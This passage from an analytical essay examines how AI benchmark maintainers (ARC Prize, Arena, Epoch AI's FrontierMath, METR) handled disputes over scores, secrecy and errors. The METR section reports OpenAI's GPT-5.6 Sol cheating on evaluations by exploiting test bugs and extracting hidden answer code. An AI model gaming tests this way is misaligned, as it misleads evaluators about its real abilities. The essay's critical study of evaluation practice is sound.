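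Admitting error does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Less than two months after the retraction, reporters again covered its test scores widely when it released Astra. In an article on that release, Forlini mentioned an earlier dispute about Meta's benchmark scores but not SWE-bench Pro. This is weak evidence, since few people outside programming would have noticed the retraction. Some researchers may have thought better of OpenAI for publishing it, which would be consistent with Suchman's account of moral legitimacy.

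The second admission also carried fairly little risk for OpenAI. SWE-bench Pro belonged to Scale AI, so OpenAI was mostly reporting faults in another company's work. OpenAI had no lasting need for either test. The programming table in its Astra announcement left out SWE-bench and used six other measures, one of them OpenAI's own. A similar admission would have been riskier for a small organisation known for a single benchmark.

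### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation gained a stronger position by defining ARC-AGI-3. It released the test in March 2026 to measure how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A system scores well by finishing the games in few moves compared with people. The foundation publishes some games, keeps others back for official scores, and produces those scores itself.

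To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, sends its moves back, and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. A harness may also provide tools, such as a way to run code. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. For example, it may do worse in a long game if it can't see its earlier work.

To compare models under equal conditions, the foundation kept scores from harnesses designed for the games off its official leaderboard and created a separate community leaderboard for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warned readers not to treat those scores as evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

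OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games with the official harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), OpenAI blamed two features of the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its version was closer to how people use its products.

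Five weeks later the foundation tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the hidden games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that used OpenAI's memory features. Even with its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize said it would publish both kinds of score from then on. The timing suggests that OpenAI's complaint had some influence, but the reason the foundation gave was that the two harnesses help answer different questions.

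There are good arguments for both harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model write notes for itself, which the foundation thinks should be enough for a future AGI. The argument for the other harness is that people playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and customers who buy Astra can use the memory features too. So the lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is better for judging what OpenAI's whole system can do.

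Neither argument justifies comparing scores across the two harnesses. In its announcement, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison with Sol was 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous improvement. It also reported that Nvidia had built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. A buyer can therefore infer very little from the difference between 99.9% and 30.2% about whether Astra is better than Opus 5.

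OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the results. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, and its co-founder Greg Brockman declared the start of the AGI era at a press briefing, according to TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it could disagree with OpenAI without changing its position.

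OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation were not opponents, however. OpenAI's announcement quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and was the best model the foundation had tested. The foundation had treated OpenAI's earlier o3 model in much the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In the same post, the foundation said it looked forward to designing future benchmarks with OpenAI and others. That hope gives the foundation some reason to please OpenAI, which makes its decision to publish the lower Astra score more creditable.

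Reporters differed over which number to use. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. But on launch day Buntz (2026) led with the foundation's lower score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the blogger Simon Willison used that score to qualify OpenAI's figure. Both writers treated the foundation rather than OpenAI as the better guide to what the test showed. This looks more like accepting a definer's right to judge than anything in the SWE-bench case. However, the foundation had also published a full table with a clear explanation, which they may have found convincing whoever gave it.

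OpenAI's internal tests had no outside maintainer who could provide a second figure. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that the model's score on a company test for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had been correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the other changes in the post favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to explain them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test, and readers had no way to work out which score was right.

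## Arena and FrontierMath: undisclosed arrangements with developers

When OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed about Astra, readers knew how each had produced its score. At the start of 2025, people who quoted two other well-known tests knew much less. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, let companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. OpenAI had the answers to Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, which it had paid for. Both arrangements became widely known between January and April 2025.

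### How votes become a rating

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that

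probability that A beats B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, B beats C in 75 out of 100, and A never meets C. If C's strength is 1, B's must be 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%. A's must be 4.5, because 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 3) is 60%. A should therefore beat C about 82% of the time. Arena reports strengths on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A would lead B by 70 points and B would lead C by 191. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of votes.

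The prediction about A and C assumes that visitors kept asking the same kinds of question. It could be badly wrong if most visitors were asking riddles when they compared A with B, but asking for computer code when they compared B with C. Visitors also vote for the answer they prefer, which may be wrong.

### Llama 4 and the private tests

Arena had long let companies test unreleased models on it under invented names, and its visitors enjoyed trying them early. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had reached second place on Arena. Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters and gave the public a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the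 public version to its ranking and promised clearer rules, a response Willison later called a "pseudo-apology".

At the end of the month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that the customised model was one of many. They combined several datasets covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they collected random contests from the site over three months and recorded what the unnamed models' answers revealed about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta in a separate Arena ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. Nobody had to publish the results for a private version, so a company could publish only its best score.

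The big companies also received far more data. Based on the contests their models had taken part in, OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

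This data is valuable because visitors' questions recur, so a company that has seen one month's questions can anticipate some of the next month's. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but any one test is equally likely to give 1190 or 1210. A company that tests the model once will get 1200 on average. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, it will get 1210 three times out of four, and 1205 on average. With five copies the average is above 1209, though the model's true score is still 1200.

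Real errors are closer to a bell curve. In that case the best of several identical copies will be too high by about

- 0.56 standard errors with 2 copies
- 1.54 standard errors with 10 copies
- 2.0 standard errors with 27 copies.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, two identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the top score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high, which could move that copy up several places.

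Companies normally test versions that differ from each other, so picking the best one also picks a model that voters really do like more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1097 and 1059. But the winner may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested each copy against one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena's visitors, with another AI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the other one. So a developer can probably use Arena data to get better at Arena's kind of question without making its model better in general. But no humans voted in this experiment, so it can't show how many places a developer would gain on the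 real leaderboard.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's findings. It put the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost would disappear as new votes came in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger boost from its simulation, but the figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena correctly replied that such numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to include.

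Arena was also right that new votes shrink the error. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes on the same model will bring the error down to about 5.5 points. But a company announces its rank on the day it releases the model, when the error is largest.

On fairness, LMArena said any developer could submit as many private versions as the site could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that a careful reader of the old policy could have missed this.

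Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that Singh and colleagues report for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing their model less often than its rivals. They had also sent Arena the two identical copies without mentioning that they were identical.

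Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena adopted some of them in the policy that LMArena (2025) published that September:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, only what the system can handle |
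| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models with uncertain scores more often | Uncertain scores count, but so do high ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

In April 2026 Arena (2026) published rules that addressed the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one the public will get. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different or is not available within two weeks. Scores from private testing now count as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena records scoring changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which it was still updating in October 2026.

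*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later text of Arena's policy, still allows several private versions. Arena stopped the practice that had embarrassed it in April but openly kept the one Singh and colleagues most wanted it to give up. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this is still an improvement, because critics now know which rule they are objecting to.

### What OpenAI had bought

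Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the paper's first four versions had not mentioned the support. Many of the people who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed and had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. *Fortune* covered the story on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

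Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, and Epoch AI needed its written permission to share either with anyone else. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the funder, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose funding and data access in future.

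Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train its models on the problems, and no one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company that has a test can benefit without training on it, by running each version of a new model on the problems and keeping the version that does best. This inflates the score for the same reason as on Arena, and no other developer could do it with the problems OpenAI had.

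As a safeguard, Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The set wasn't finished in January, so Epoch could not yet use it to confirm o3's score. With only 50 problems, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could score between about 13% and 37% by luck alone. The set could help detect a model that had memorised hundreds of answers, but probably not one that had gained a few points through selection.

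### Secret questions and hidden mistakes

Keeping questions secret stops models from memorising the answers, as with DARPA's hidden test sets, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions. SWE-bench's problems were public, so programmers could see that some were unfair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process, including Arena and companies that write their own secret tests. Anyone who quotes these scores has to trust that the maintainer set fair questions, marked the answers correctly, and did not show the questions to a company whose models take the test.

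Arena avoids part of the problem because its visitors write new questions every day. But companies see the questions their models answer, so the questions are hidden mostly from the public. FrontierMath's secrecy had a similar gap, since OpenAI owned the test and its models were also tested on it.

FrontierMath also had many hidden errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, after human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. If every error had caused a right answer to count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

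Scores rose on the corrected problems, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI's posts as copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well, but was a poor measure of how good each model was. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* had presented Tier 4, the hardest problems, as largely unsolved because all the models together had solved only 17 of its 48 private problems by January 2026. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems. Some of those may have looked so hard because any correct answer would have been marked wrong.

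These errors had survived for a year and a half. Epoch AI has made only 12 of the problems public, so other researchers had little chance of finding the errors. OpenAI was much better placed to find them, although there is no evidence that it did. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects with OpenAI, so the company that owned most of the test was also involved in checking it. Still, Epoch AI published a damaging figure about its own best-known test, which was braver than OpenAI's criticism of a test owned by Scale AI.

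### A simulated market

Secrecy could also have effects unrelated to cheating or mistakes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this by simulating six developers competing for 51 groups of consumers over 40 rounds. An evaluator publishes benchmark scores, and a regulator, funders and the media react to events. In some runs, language models make the decisions for these institutions, and in others the institutions follow simple rules.

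Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, including coding, safety and communication. Each benchmark and each group of consumers gives these areas different weights. The researchers compared a developer's benchmark score with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When they made the benchmarks private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank for most benchmarks but grew for a few.

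The gap between a model's score and its value to users can grow without any cheating, because hiding a test may also change what it rewards. For example, a model might earn 90 points for coding and 50 for communication. Users who care equally about both would give it 70. A public benchmark that puts three-quarters of its weight on coding would give it 80, a gap of 10 points. If the private version puts nine-tenths of its weight on coding, the model gets 86 and the gap grows to 16.

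Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and it isn't evidence about real markets. They chose weights that build in a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what consumers need. They also chose how much each group of consumers trusts leaderboards, so the results can't show whether disclosing a deal with a developer would raise or lower that trust. But researchers could test the main idea on real benchmarks by checking whether the hidden questions cover the same skills as the published ones.

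### What the maintainers lost

If the disputes cost either maintainer money, later payments more than made up for it. Before it became a company, Arena had lived on grants and donations from Google's data-science site Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Together AI, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. It became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute. Its later rounds appear in PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025), a company announcement by LMArena (2026), and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*:

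| | May 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $100 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| Valuation | $600 million | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Latest reported annual revenue rate | None reported | Over $30 million | $100 million |

The first funding round came only three weeks after *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and its investors had probably already decided to invest when the paper appeared. Those who invested in 2026 had plenty of time to read the criticism. But a high valuation mainly shows that investors expect Arena to make money, and they could expect this even if they thought its ranking was unfair.

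Arena's monthly visitors also grew from 5 million to 10 million between January and June 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. But visitors can use the models for free, and many may never look at the ranking. Arena's paying customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which it also ranks. They pay to learn what users like, which would be useful to them even if they didn't think Arena had the right to rank them.

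Epoch AI's largest listed funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. It gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in April 2024, $70,000 in March 2025 specifically to improve FrontierMath, and $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the dispute. In October 2026, after the correction, it gave $22.7 million. The European Union's AI Office also paid for technical consultations that year. Coefficient Giving's later grants may have had little to do with FrontierMath, because it had supported Epoch AI since 2022, long before the test existed, and Epoch AI also studies computing power, data centres and the economics of AI.

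Other organisations kept using the scores. The statistics website Our World in Data created its chart, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a year after the funding dispute and four months before the correction. Citation counts are a poor measure of acceptance, because a paper that attacks a benchmark also cites it. Dave and colleagues describe Arena as a useful complement to fixed tests, but a few pages earlier they cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* as evidence that people manipulate leaderboards.

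### Why they survived

Arena's new rules can't explain much of its success. It raised its first $100 million before writing them, and they still allowed private testing. Disclosure probably helped more, because a reader who knows that a company may have tested 27 versions can treat the company's launch-day rank with caution. But most people who see such a rank in an announcement have never read Arena's policy.

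The critics also made it easier for Arena to survive. Singh and colleagues praised the work behind Arena and wanted it to reform, and Arena called their criticism "an opportunity for collaboration". Hamann and Ringel found similar exchanges between university rankers and their critics.

Epoch AI did little to remedy the arrangement beyond disclosing it. OpenAI kept the problems and nearly all the solutions. Funders who already knew Epoch AI may have concluded that it had been careless rather than dishonest, and its detailed account of the agreement would have supported that view. Other developers could also see from the published terms exactly what advantage OpenAI had, but they kept working with Epoch AI. Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025 and had one of its systems tested on FrontierMath in 2026.

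A shortage of alternatives matters in both cases, though more for FrontierMath. Few people can write research-level mathematics problems, and their time is expensive. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, which suggests that few others were willing to pay. A rival to Arena needs many voters, but attracting them is possible. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a competitor of that name with about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees. Like Arena, it earns most of its money by selling evaluations and data to AI developers, so it has the same conflict of interest.

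In October 2026 Arena began to rank models on alignment, which here means whether they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or claim to have finished work they haven't done. The company said the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in real use, and that it was taking on that role, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. Arena became known for counting which answers people prefer, and it is now asking the public to accept its judgement on a very different question. Several models from OpenAI, one of its customers, lead the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. That order may be accurate, but Arena's authority on safety will first be seriously tested when it ranks a major customer's new model near the bottom and the customer has to decide whether to accept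 the result.

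## METR's time horizon

Arena and Epoch AI explained their arrangements with developers after outsiders complained. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published warnings about its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, from the beginning. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has about a 50% chance of completing. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR in April 2026 as obscure, but said its chart of time horizons had become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

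### How METR calculates it

Most benchmark scores are hard to interpret, because a model that solves 60% of one set of problems may do much better or worse on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human time as a common unit. They published the first version in March 2025, and calculated it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out one kind of file from a list of names. The longest take up to 30 hours.
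2. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated the times for 21 other tasks.
3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results: chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β). Here t is the human time for a task, and β is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer.
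5. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has a β of 1 and crosses 50% at two hours, so the model's time horizon is two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is half an hour for this model. The model might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, so neither figure is the time it spends working.

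Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. If the trend continued and held for real work, models would be able to do month-long software tasks by about 2029.

The paper warned that its tasks were tidier than real work. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised most of the technical report but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its careful qualifications. Many people saw only a screenshot of the chart. In January, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the paper's main authors said that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

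### Changes to the scale

A week after that note, METR (2026) released a new version with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. The new tasks changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Progress since 2023 now looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of 165. METR said the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so it was now measuring a slightly different quantity. It judged the change worthwhile and, like US News when it revises its formula, didn't need anyone's permission to make it.

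In February METR (2026) reported that the newest models had nearly outgrown the enlarged set of tasks. When few tasks are longer than a model's horizon, METR has little data on where the curve should cross 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's steepness. Suppose two models each succeed at 70% of eight-hour tasks. The first also succeeds at 95% of quarter-hour tasks, and the curve through both points crosses 50% at about 32 hours. The second succeeds at 99% of quarter-hour tasks, so its curve is steeper and crosses at about 17.5 hours. The second model gets a much shorter horizon even though it does better on the short tasks and equally well on the long ones.

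Similarly, when METR (2026) tried changing the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A mistake in METR's software also inflated the horizons of the strongest models by penalising steep curves. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR was already reporting. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But Lee had to move his cursor over a dot on the chart to see the range.

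In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a notice on the page, METR now warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model with its standard testing software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

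METR then had to decide how to score the cheating. R&D World gives the results:

| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

When METR excluded the attempts, it lost the data for several long tasks, and its range for the time horizon was 13 to 11,400 hours.

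A simpler case shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of half-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 20% of attempts, cheats in 50% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate on the long tasks is 20% and its horizon is about 3.3 hours. If attempts with cheating are excluded, the rate is 40% and the horizon is 5.7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 24.5 hours.

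METR's usual rule makes sense if the horizon is meant to describe useful work, because an employer doesn't want a program that passes only by reading the answers. But a model that read the answers might have been able to do the task without them, so the rule could understate its ability. That would be a serious error for an organisation that looks for dangerous abilities.

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Transformer and eWeek conveyed this warning in their headlines, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* and *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). After that, critics could not embarrass METR by revealing that a different scoring rule gave a different result.

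### What critics dispute

METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task it lists as eight hours could take two. METR's rough attempts to correct for errors in task lengths cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of this effect. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, with about five years' experience on average.

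Shorter tasks were scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. It argued that developers could easily optimize for them, perhaps unintentionally, because METR had published their topics. Replying to another critic's post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

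METR later recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had published in full. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks for memorised answers found none. METR suspects that the model is just good at the kind of task METR removed.

Another complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that reliability is AI's main problem and that a chart of tasks that models fail half the time does not address it. The tasks a model can complete reliably can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, a model with a two-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on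 tasks of up to about 39 minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than two minutes.

METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, although it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the original paper. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The similar growth rates are a good defence of the trend, but a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised still needs to know how often the model fails.

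METR agrees with critics that its tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons there differed in length. Its tasks are also neater than most jobs, in which people work with colleagues and no program can mark the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tried to measure the difference with data from inside AI companies. He estimated that AI agents reached 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that people project from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

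Part of that gap may arise because the companies and METR estimated how long tasks would take different kinds of people. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's figures describe its own experienced staff, a 33-fold gap could shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. But Naam found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected, and a fixed difference between contractors and staff can't explain that. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

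*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, identifies another problem with the statistics. It does not assume that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and it finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Models made the easier gain between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, so the chart may overstate how fast they improved in those years.

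METR has since added other measures. One of them, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In its first trial, a contest to train a small language model quickly, the six AI models tested had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update to the time horizon, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test. On tasks with checkable answers,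 the best models' time horizons had reached about a working week and were doubling every 3.6 months, according to an article in *The Information* cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

### Who relies on the horizon

Forecasters have used the chart most. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid progress, calling it "the best benchmark currently available" for predicting very capable AI. This is weaker than saying they trust METR, since they could switch to a better benchmark if one appeared.

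The figure has also reached governments. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The two-hour figure matches METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time, but they credited it only to "one study". Officials could use the number without learning who had defined it, as in Desrosières's example of the unemployment rate.

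AI companies compete for the longest horizon, according to the Indian Express, and METR has used the horizon to judge how risky their models are. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, when it concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Judging risk requires a more precise measure than charting progress does, and the top of that range is more than twice the central estimate.

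Some of METR's critics respect it but reject its chart. Naam calls METR's staff honest and competent in the same article in which he calls the chart wrong, and Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks. METR has thus earned some credit from opponents, while Freedom House's ratings, according to Sarah Bush, carry weight mainly with people who share its outlook. But Naam and Marcus credit METR only for good work, and neither accepts its measure as the way to settle how capable AI is.

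### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

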